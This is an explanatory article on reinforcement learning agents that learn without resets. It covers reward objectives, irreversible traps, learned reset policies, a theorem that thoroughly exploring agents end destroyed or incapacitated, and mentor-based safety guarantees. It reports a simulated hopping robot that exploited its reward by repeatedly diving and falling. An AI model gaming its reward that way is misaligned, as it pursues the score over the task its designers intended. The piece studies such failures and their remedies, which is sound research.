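# How continual learning agents fail when nothing resets them

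## What a reset does for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the positions of the pieces on a board, and chooses an action. The world around it changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the reward, which scores what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Learning means changing those weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

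Researchers usually run this loop in episodes. An episode is one bounded attempt at a task, such as one game of Go or 1,000 steps of a simulated walk. Afterwards, the software resets the world to a starting state, and the next attempt begins independently. After enough episodes, the developers stop training, freeze the weights and deploy the finished policy. An agent trained this way is an episodic learner. A continual learner keeps learning for as long as it acts, without episodes, and carries on from wherever its last action left it. Continual learners usually learn from reward too, often with nearly the same algorithms.

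The best-known results in the field come from episodic learners. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) lists, among others, the Go program AlphaGo, the poker program DeepStack and a network that reached human level at Atari video games. All of them trained in episodes and learned nothing more once evaluation began. Their training included resets, whose contribution is easy to overlook.

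### Four operations with one name

"Reset" can mean returning the world to a start state, or ending the sum of rewards the agent is maximising so that later rewards don't count towards it. It can also mean clearing the agent's memory, which for a language model's short-term memory means clearing its context, the text it is currently working from. Finally, it can mean freezing the agent's weights or restoring them from a saved copy, called a checkpoint. In a simulator, the world returns to its start state at the same moment the sum of rewards ends, so people seldom distinguish these operations.

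Gym Hopper is a standard test task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. An episode ends when the robot falls, when its torso tips backward or when 1,000 steps have passed. The simulator then instantly stands the robot up at its starting point, with a little random noise in its pose. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, separated the end of the episode from the robot's reset. In their version, the simulator still stood a fallen robot back up, but the episode continued, so rewards kept adding to the same sum and the lift back to standing counted as another step.

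As a result, the robot learned to dive instead of hop. In Hopper, the robot earns one point for every step without a fall, plus its forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. In episodic training, a fall ends the episode and the robot loses everything it could still have earned, which acts as a penalty for falling that isn't written into the reward. In the continuing setting, the robot lost only one point for a fall and was then stood back up at no further penalty. Diving forward is faster than hopping, so it repeatedly dived, fell and was stood up again. In most runs it collected more reward per step than the agent trained in episodes, but its total between falls stayed below 1,000, roughly what the robot gets for standing still. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant point and subtracted 500 for each fall, the agent did as well as the one trained in episodes.

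Systems in everyday use have some of these resets and lack others. One example is a video recommender whose operator retrains it every day on what people clicked. Nothing returns the viewers to the tastes they had before the recommendations began, so the world has no reset. Each viewer's history stays on file, so the memory has no reset either. If the designers count clicks per visit, the sum of rewards may well end with each visit, but then it leaves out the effect of a recommendation on next month's viewing. The operator can restore last week's weights, but the restored model would still face this week's audience.

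A chatbot with persistent memory carries information from one conversation to the next, whereas opening a new chat used to clear everything in the model's context. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts that ChatGPT gained a list of saved notes in April 2024 and, a year later, a background process that distils memories from past conversations; in June 2026 the company began to roll out a more capable system built on that process. Users can read a summary of the memories and correct it, but unless they do, each conversation starts with what the system kept from earlier ones. The model's weights stay fixed between releases, and no running sum of rewards guides it while it chats.

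The coding model Composer, from the software company Cursor, comes closest to continual learning in the weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. The company serves a version of the model to its users, turns their reactions into reward, adjusts all the weights and releases a new version, as often as every five hours. The users and their code do not return to a starting state between versions. But the sum of rewards is soon complete, because most interactions are short and feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. The weights also stay fixed for a few hours at a time, and staff run each new version through a set of tests before release.

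| System | World returns to a start state | Sum of rewards closes | Memory clears | Weights hold still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot trained in episodes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has any | Yes, after training |
| Recommender retrained on clicks | No | Often, at the end of a visit | No | Only between retrainings |
| Chatbot with persistent memory | No | No sum runs during use | No, unless the user deletes it | Yes, between releases |
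| Coding model retrained from use | No | Yes, after a short interaction | Usually, between tasks | Only for some hours |

### Three ways to add up reward

Whether the sum closes decides what the agent is trying to maximise, and here some notation helps. Write $R_t$ for the reward at time step $t$ and $\pi$ for the policy. In the episodic setting the objective is the expected return, the total reward from a starting state to the last step $T$ of the episode:

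$$J_{\text{episode}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that chance might bring while the agent follows $\pi$, including the random choice of starting state. Without a last step this sum can grow for ever, and two policies that both earn infinite reward are hard to rank. One remedy is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

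$$J_{\gamma}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{k+1}\right]$$

The other is to ask for the average reward, meaning reward per time step over an indefinitely long run:

$$r(\pi) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=1}^{h} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t]$$

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of two policies. The steady policy earns 1 point per step forever. The reckless policy earns 3 points per step for ten steps, but then the robot breaks a leg that nobody will repair and earns nothing more.

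| Objective | Steady | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a 10-step episode | 10 | 30 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 10 | 19.5 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | 28.7 |
| Average reward | 1 | 0 |

The episodic objective favours the reckless policy, which is right in a simulator because the reset restores the leg at step eleven. The same policy is disastrous for a robot whose leg stays broken. A discounted objective can favour either policy, depending on the discount factor. The two policies tie where $3(1-\gamma^{10}) = 1$, at a discount factor of about 0.96, and the steady one wins above that value. This example illustrates a general result from 1962. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) cites the result, which is that every problem has a critical discount factor above which the best discounted policy also maximises average reward. A designer rarely knows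 that critical value beforehand.

Average reward has weaknesses too, though it seems the natural choice for a continual learner. Rewards over any finite stretch of time don't affect it, so a policy that wastes its first million steps and earns 1 point per step afterwards scores the same as the steady robot. Elelimy and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that average reward is a fair measure only if the agent can get from any part of the world to any other. Otherwise, a high average may just mean that the agent happened to end up in a rich region, and a low one that it got stuck early in a poor region.

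In practice, most researchers train with discounting, whatever they believe about objectives. Farrahi and Mahmood report average reward, but their algorithm maximises the discounted sum. Mohamed and colleagues say average reward is arguably more natural for tasks without an end, but they use discounted algorithms because those are much more mature. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than one per cent of its value, so a continual learner trained this way still gives almost no weight to consequences that far ahead, even though no episode cuts them off.

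### What resets supply unnoticed

Most obviously, a reset lets an agent recover from mistakes. An episodic agent can fall repeatedly and lose at most the rest of one episode each time. A continual learner has to undo the damage by its own actions, and some states may be traps that it can never leave. Even experimenters who study the removal of resets tend to keep the ones that follow a failure. Farrahi and Mahmood removed only the resets triggered by a clock. Their simulator still reset robots that had fallen over, because learning to stand up again under the existing rewards would be far harder, "if not impossible".

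Resets also supply varied starting points. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target, and the simulator normally resets the arm every 50 steps. Farrahi and Mahmood adapted the task so that the target moved only after a successful reach, which earned 100 points. They ran the same algorithm ten times with the timed resets and ten times without, for a million steps each. Without the resets, most runs either failed or learned much more slowly. The arm stood still for long periods or jammed against the limit of its base joint, and it visited a much narrower range of positions.

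They propose that the failure comes from how the algorithm, soft actor-critic, picks actions. It estimates each action's long-run value and favours actions with high estimates, with a bonus for randomness. When they dropped the bonus and scrambled the estimates at every step, the arm kept moving and hitting targets. When they held one random set of estimates fixed, the arm made no successful reach in the second half of the run. An agent whose estimates have settled therefore tends to stop exploring, and the timed resets had masked this by moving the arm for it. Raising the policy's randomness whenever performance stalled or fell recovered the lost performance, both in simulation and on a real robot. These results cover only one algorithm, and others may explore better, but the failure occurred on Reacher, which is about as simple as a robot task gets.

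Resets also make trials independent. If a policy is fixed and every episode starts afresh, the returns of a hundred episodes are a hundred independent samples, and researchers can average them and compute a margin of error. Without resets, each stretch of experience begins where the previous one ended. If a continual learner gets stuck at step ten and runs for another million steps, the whole run counts, for most purposes, as one observation. Researchers get around this by starting many copies of the agent from scratch, as Farrahi and Mahmood did with their ten runs. The experimenter then still relies on resets between runs, although the agent gets none during a run, and this method is not available for a system already at work among real users.

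A world reset also limits how long the effects of an action can last. Mohamed and colleagues built a test environment, AgarCL, that removes this limit. It is a version of the online game Agar.io, in which round cells move around a dish, eat food pellets and swallow smaller cells. The agent's cell starts with a mass of 25 and reappears at that mass if a larger cell swallows it. The agent starts over, but the rest of the dish does not reset. The cell that ate the agent keeps the mass it gained, so a mistake in one life leaves a stronger opponent in the next. In an ordinary episodic game, a reset would erase both the agent's loss and the opponent's gain.

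Freezing the weights gives testers a fixed policy to evaluate, so the policy that passes a test on Monday is the same one that runs on Friday. A continual learner keeps changing after the test, perhaps only a little, so the result applies to an earlier version of the agent.

A fixed policy does not always perform well, though. Mohamed and colleagues saved policies after 32 million and 48 million steps of training, then had them keep playing AgarCL without further learning. Their performance collapsed over time in the harder settings, where the game changed more as it went on, but not in the easier ones. Among the agents that kept learning, none of the standard algorithms achieved sustained competence in the full game, and neither did three methods designed specifically for continual learning.

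### Four foundations that assume a reset

Elelimy and colleagues argue that these dependencies lie in the foundations of standard reinforcement learning as well as in the choice of test environments. They identify four foundations that conflict with learning that never stops.

Textbooks model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. This model permits traps, but researchers usually add assumptions that exclude them, for example that every state can be reached from every other. Resetting a game of Go to the opening position makes such an assumption true. Outside games, agents do not get to revisit earlier states. Elelimy and colleagues also draw on Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent's understanding of it that it will seem to keep changing even if its laws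 are constant.

One proposal is to replace the Markov model with a history process, which does not require any situation to recur. Let $A$ be the set of actions, $O$ the set of observations, and $H$ the set of all finite sequences of actions and observations. The environment is a function $e: H \times A \to \Delta(O)$ that takes the history so far and the next action and returns probabilities for the next observation. An agent is a function $\lambda: H \to \Delta(A)$ from histories to probabilities over actions.

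Another foundation is the goal of research. Standard work aims at a finished product, such as an optimal policy, and tests it in a separate phase. An agent that never stops learning has no finished product, so Elelimy and colleagues propose studying its behaviour over time, with all past experience as training and all future experience as the test. They also reject evaluation by expected total reward, because estimating an expectation requires repeated trials from similar starts. The usual benchmarks are either episodic or endless tasks that researchers cut into episodes for convenience, so they favour methods that need the other three foundations. They therefore argue that replacing only one foundation does not work, because the other three draw research back to the old approach.

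Elelimy and colleagues draw on bandit problems to answer the objection that an agent has nothing to learn from without repetition. In these problems, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Even if an adversary sets the payouts, some strategies provably do almost as well as the best single machine would have done in hindsight. This guarantee assumes very little about the world. The proposed measure, deviation regret, also compares the agent with alternatives after the fact. It measures how much better the agent could have done by acting differently in the situations it actually reached. This is fairer to an unlucky agent than average reward is. It also appears to be lenient towards an agent that ruined its own prospects early and then made the best of them, since most of the situations that count towards its score come after the damage.

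How widely the critique applies depends on the big world hypothesis. Elelimy and colleagues accept that in grid worlds and board games a fixed solution exists and continual learning is unnecessary. It is unclear how much of the real world resembles those cases for a sufficiently large model. Coding suggests that the old foundations can still support a lot. Jackson and colleagues, who have good reason to promote learning from live use, write that training in simulated coding environments "has worked very well", although they could not simulate the user accurately.

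### Which deployed systems learn from use

As of late 2026, most deployed language models do not change their weights in use. Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) says that language models "remain largely static" after deployment and proposes a separate "sleep" phase for absorbing new knowledge into the weights, which is still research and not yet a product. Users easily misunderstand this. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, because developers make those adjustments in large batches before release.

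Text does change, as in ChatGPT's memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, from April 2026, describes another case, in which agents write what they have learned into files that later sessions can read. Several agents can share one store, and developers can trace each memory to the session it came from or roll the store back to an earlier version. Anthropic (2026) also offers a process that checks and enriches the memories between sessions and, like OpenAI, calls it "dreaming". The Japanese company Rakuten credits the memory feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors, but this is a customer's testimonial, not a controlled comparison.

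An agent that keeps a text memory is a continual learner even though its weights never change, because its actions depend on its memory as well as its weights. Some experimental systems also rewrite their own instructions and tools, and researchers call these self-evolving agents. One advantage of text over weights is that a person can read it and delete a line.

Cursor is the clear exception on weights, having trained both Composer and its code-completion model, Tab, on live use. For Tab, Cursor said it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather data for the next training step. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues report a comparison on live users in which the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, both modest gains. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor had been renamed Grok Build by 30 November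 2026.

Other companies have reasons to hold back from routine weight updates. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes such updates as a problem of trust as much as tooling, because a team would first need good ways to handle forgetting and deliberately poisoned data, test each version for lost abilities, and roll back a bad one. Its guess is that the practice will catch on first where use is heavy and feedback is clear. Code completion fits that description about as well as any product, since users accept or reject each suggestion within seconds.

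## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Rolling back an agent's weights to an earlier version does not restore a file it deleted or repair a robot's broken leg. Some mistakes lead into traps, which are sets of states that an agent can enter but never leave. *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is learning to stack blocks and knocks one off the table. If its arm can't reach the floor, the robot can't retrieve the block.

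An environment is ergodic if an agent with a suitable policy can get from every state to every other with probability 1. Such an environment has no traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that it also holds no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

Recovery can still be slow. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) quotes a bound on regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. In an ergodic environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, a good algorithm's regret after $t$ steps grows no faster than roughly $dS\sqrt{At}$, where $d$ is the diameter, the number of steps an agent needs on average to get from one state to any other. Since $\sqrt{t}$ grows more slowly than $t$, the average regret per step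 shrinks towards zero. The harder it is to get back from a state, the larger the diameter and the weaker the bound. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

An agent can also be stuck in a state that it could leave with a better policy. This differs from a true trap, which no policy can escape. A robot lying on its back may be in either situation, depending on whether its legs are strong enough to turn it over. If they are, more training will free it, and if not, it needs outside help. The agent can't tell which from its own data, because a long run of failed attempts is consistent with both. The confusion is common because states are often easier to enter than to leave. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that falling down is easier than getting back up.

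### Small risks over long runs

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step but has a 0.1% chance of ruin at each step, and a ruined agent earns nothing. Its chance of surviving $n$ steps is $0.999^n$. The table compares an agent that is never reset with one whose world returns to the start every 100 steps.

| Steps | Chance of no ruin, without resets | Average points, without resets | Average points, reset every 100 steps |
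|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 95 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 632 | 951 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 999 | 9,511 |

With resets, an agent that makes an irreversible mistake loses only the rest of that episode, so it keeps about 95% of the points over any number of episodes. Without resets, it has almost no chance of still earning points after 10,000 steps. Resets also let the agent use what it learned from the mistake in its next attempt, which a continual learner never gets.

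An agent has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 steps only if its risk of an irreversible mistake is about one in 95,000 per step. No constant risk above zero is low enough for an endless run, so the risk has to fall quickly as the agent learns. If the risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the chance of surviving $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. If the risk is $1/(t+1)^2$, the chance of survival never drops below one half. The average risk per step goes to zero in both cases, so a falling average is not enough to keep an agent safe.

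### Stuck in a world without traps

The Reacher task from the previous section has no traps, since the simulated arm can always swing back to where it was. Even so, the arm often got stuck when Farrahi and Mahmood removed the timed resets. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a target, so if it never reached one, its rewards gave no indication that another position would be better.

The tests described earlier suggested that the failure came from value estimates that stop changing. To find out whether the learning algorithm's bonus for randomness was also a cause, Farrahi and Mahmood removed the value estimates and kept only the bonus. The arm kept reaching targets at every level of randomness they tried, and at all but the default level it did better than with the full algorithm.

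That leaves the value estimates as the likely cause. Farrahi and Mahmood suggest that a few actions in a few positions get much higher estimates than the rest, so the policy keeps choosing them for long stretches. In their August 2026 version, they emphasize how slowly the estimates change.

Further experiments tested several remedies on Reacher and on a second task, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks down a corridor. Without timed resets, this robot often came to rest against a wall and stopped moving its joints. The simulator still returned it to the start whenever it rolled onto its back, but not when it was leaning against a wall.

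| Remedy | How it works | Result without timed resets |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large actions | Discourages the forceful movements that jam a joint | Did not restore learning |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales signals inside the value network, so that estimates vary less | Restored learning on both tasks |
| Randomness toggle | Raises the policy's randomness if the last 100 steps earned no more than the 100 before | Restored learning on both tasks |
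| Novelty bonus | Adds reward for unfamiliar observations | Restored learning, but more slowly than the toggle and layer normalisation combined |

The ranking of the remedies changed on a real robot arm, which had to use camera images to keep a ball on a screen from falling. Layer normalisation led to emergency stops on every attempt, and combining it with the toggle also failed. The arm learned the task only when the toggle was used alone. Each result on the arm comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about which remedy is best. It does suggest that a remedy tuned in simulation may not work on hardware, where there is no easy way to start over.

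### Learning to go back

An agent can also learn to undo what it has done. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies side by side, and most later work on learned resets builds on theirs. A forward policy attempts the task. A reset policy then tries to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state, and it gets more reward the closer it comes. The two alternate, so the forward policy can try again without a person setting up each attempt. Han and colleagues had trained such pairs in 2015, but their reset policy took over only after the forward policy had failed.

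In *Leave no Trace*, the reset policy can intervene before the agent makes a mistake it cannot undo. The agent learns an estimate, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, of how well a reset would go if it took action $a$ in state $s$. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this is the estimated probability of success. The program checks the estimate before every action of the forward policy. If the estimate is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check, so the agent can explore a larger region.

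The estimate is sometimes wrong, so the program can still call for a hard reset, in which a person, or in these experiments the simulator, puts everything back. To decide when to call for one, the program has to guess whether the agent is in a true trap. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible once $N$ attempts to reset from it have failed. Every true trap meets this condition, but so do some states that the agent would have learned to leave. If $N$ is small, the program asks for help it doesn't need, and if $N$ is large, the agent sits in true traps and learns nothing.

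In one test, a simulated arm pushed a puck that could slide permanently out of its workspace. The method reached the same reward as ordinary episodic training with half as many hard resets. On a running task beside a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward, probably because the agent spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff. Raising $N$ from one to four on the puck task cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than a quarter.

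In another test, an agent with only a forward policy and no resets failed to learn to swing a ball into a cup, even though the task was fully reversible. Unlike the Reacher arm, which had got stuck in a useless position, this agent earned the maximum reward by keeping the ball in the cup once it was there, so it never practised catching from below.

Eysenbach and colleagues say their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. The method therefore reduces the number of hard resets but does not eliminate them.

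Later methods learn faster. Patil and colleagues let the agent change direction as soon as it is confident of reaching its current goal, so it spends less time in areas it has already mastered. Their method set or matched the best reset-free results on three of the four simulated robot tasks in the EARL benchmark. On two of them, closing a door and inserting a peg, it did as well as or better than an agent trained with frequent resets. However, none of these tasks contains an irreversible state, so the results only cover states that an agent can learn to leave. Patil and colleagues warn that their method explores aggressively and may be poorly suited to tasks with irreversible states.

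Nguyen and Cheng designed the first reset-free algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. Over $K$ episodes, its regret and its number of resets both grow roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so a hundred times as many episodes lead to about ten times as many resets. The proof assumes that some policy can avoid resets from every state in which an episode begins, not only the first. They describe an environment in which one wrong early action leads to a reset that puts the agent where every later episode ends in another reset.

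### Why thorough exploration ends badly

All these methods rely on someone to rescue the agent. Cohen and colleagues proved that agents that explore thoroughly with no one to rescue them end up either destroyed or incapacitated.

Their theorem concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that they eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. Write $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from then on in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the most that any policy could expect. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

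$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

in every computable environment $\nu$, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. That includes environments with traps and environments whose rules change over time. The standard is lenient about the past, much like the deviation regret described earlier. An agent in a trap meets it automatically, because from there no policy can do better.

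The other premise, the No Heaven assumption, is that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it receives less on other steps.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose a warehouse robot that often finds itself at the edge of a loading dock drives off ten times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the eleventh drive off the edge, after which every reward is the maximum. This environment is computable and consistent with everything the robot has seen. Because of the No Heaven assumption, the robot's value stays below 1. In the second environment, one more drive would raise it to 1, so a robot that never makes that drive falls short of the optimum forever. That contradicts asymptotic optimality,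 so the robot must drive off an eleventh time. The same argument applies to every later drive.

Suppose each attempt has at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ of causing an event $E$. The chance that $n$ separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Therefore, with probability 1, every event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that from some time on, the agent has no recurring, recognisable opportunity to cause $E$ with any fixed chance of success.

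If $E$ is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, anything that can act freely in the real world has some way to destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where a patient could use even a pen to do so. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

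### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends mostly on the demand that the agent be optimal in every computable environment. An agent that started out with ordinary knowledge about falling could dismiss the idea that the eleventh fall from a loading dock leads to paradise. The theorem covers only agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, and people plainly do rule some out. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

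Real agents need not be asymptotically optimal, and common exploration rules do not meet that standard in general environments. For example, an agent that acts at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ may never discover something that appears only very rarely. The Reacher arm stopped exploring long before it had tried everything. The theorem therefore does not imply that a particular robot will wreck itself. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and conclude that designers should stop treating asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous environments.

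The No Heaven assumption is easier to accept. If an agent found a way to get nearly maximal reward for ever and recognised it, it could stop exploring and so effectively freeze its policy. Dropping the assumption would not save the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time, because their exploration methods make them try everything anyway.

The conclusion is milder than it sounds, for two reasons. It sets no time limit, so an agent could run for a very long time before anything happened. It also doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for an event to become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. A robot behind a well-built fence doesn't seem incapacitated either.

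Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to asymptotic optimality as a standard because a trapped agent can satisfy it. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, yet an agent that picks wrongly counts as "optimal" from the next step onwards. According to Leike's thesis, an asymptotically optimal agent's average regret per step is guaranteed to go to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

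### Exploring too little

An agent that weighs the risks of exploring can avoid this outcome, but it may then stop exploring too soon. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for each possible environment and updates them as evidence comes in. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to "never" and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with a quarter on the first. Its discount factor is 0.9.

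At the first step, trying action 1 is worthwhile. With probability 0.25 it yields reward immediately and at every later step, which has a normalised value of 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step of reward and goes back to action 0. The expected value of trying is therefore $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$, which is higher than the 0.5 from never trying.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

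$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 in fact starts paying at step 150, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its existence, and no further evidence arrives to correct it. Research on organisations describes a similar pattern in people as the hot stove effect.

The agent has made no reasoning error, and Cohen and colleagues consider its caution sensible when exploration is dangerous. But where it stops exploring depends on its initial probabilities, and Leike proved that an unlucky or hostile choice of these can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically.

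### Letting someone else explore

Both failures arise when the agent can learn about an action only by taking it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert or a system that people already trust. Mentee usually takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs, but at some steps it hands control to the mentor and watches.

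It decides when to do this by estimating how much a spell of watching would change its beliefs, both about the environment and about the mentor. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its starting beliefs contain only a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Mentee also ends up performing at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. With $\pi^M$ for Mentee's policy, $\pi^h$ for the mentor's and $\mu$ for the true environment,

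$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\pi^M}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \geq 0$$

with probability 1. An agent that always deferred would match the mentor too, but it would use up the mentor's time and could never do better.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers, walls and traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It is generous to assume that a mentor knows every danger. Mentee's exploration is guaranteed to be as safe as the mentor's behaviour, but Mentee can still walk into a trap when it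 acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

### A guarantee about catastrophe itself

Mentee's calculations range over all computable environments, which no real computer can do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced them with a measure of how similar one situation is to another. At each step $t$ the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. Regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor's chance, where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy:

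$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The usual objective in this kind of learning is a sum of payoffs, and the standard for an algorithm is that its average loss per step goes to zero. The earlier example with a risk of $1/(t+1)$ meets this standard, even though catastrophe is eventually certain. If the objective is instead a product of payoffs, the agent's total risk has to match the mentor's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because it observes only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

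Local generalisation is the assumption that using the mentor's answer for a similar situation $x'$ in the current situation $x$ makes the result worse by at most $L$ times the distance between the two, where $L$ is a constant. For instance, if the mentor has judged a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same judgement should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, even with this assumption, safety is impossible in general. If the agent asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

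For example, let each situation be a random number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With $L = 1$, a wrong action can carry an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000. Suppose the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 0.001%.

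The way out is to assume that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. More precisely, it must belong to a class of policies that the agent knows in advance, and that class must have limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, which for two actions is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every possible combination of choices. In the coin-toss example it grows with the number of sections. Plaut and colleagues proved that regret and the rate of asking both go to zero if either of these conditions holds:

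- The VC dimension is finite, and the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated on a few points.
- The Littlestone dimension is finite. This is a stricter measure, for cases in which an adversary picks each situation after seeing what the agent has done.

Ordinary online learning works under these same conditions when no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. At each step, it draws a policy at random according to these weights. The agent takes the action that policy proposes if the current situation is close enough to an earlier one in which the mentor chose that action, and otherwise asks the mentor. This distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

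An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2025 paper also counts ordinary reward. The agent gets a single run, with no resets, in a world that may contain traps and infinitely many states. Regret is now the gap between the agent's reward and that of a mentor who starts from the same place but acts independently. If the mentor reaches the good outcome and the agent falls into the trap, regret grows at every later step. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under similar assumptions, the average regret and the rate at which the agent asks for help still go to zero. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward in such a world while becoming self-sufficient.

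How fast the agent becomes self-sufficient depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on the number of questions in a run of $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if $n = 1$ and about 530,000 if $n = 10$. For situations as complex as a camera image, the mentor would have to answer at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of examples collected beforehand could reduce the number of questions considerably.

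### What the mentor has to provide

These proofs don't require the mentor to be optimal. They compare the agent with whatever the mentor would have done, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

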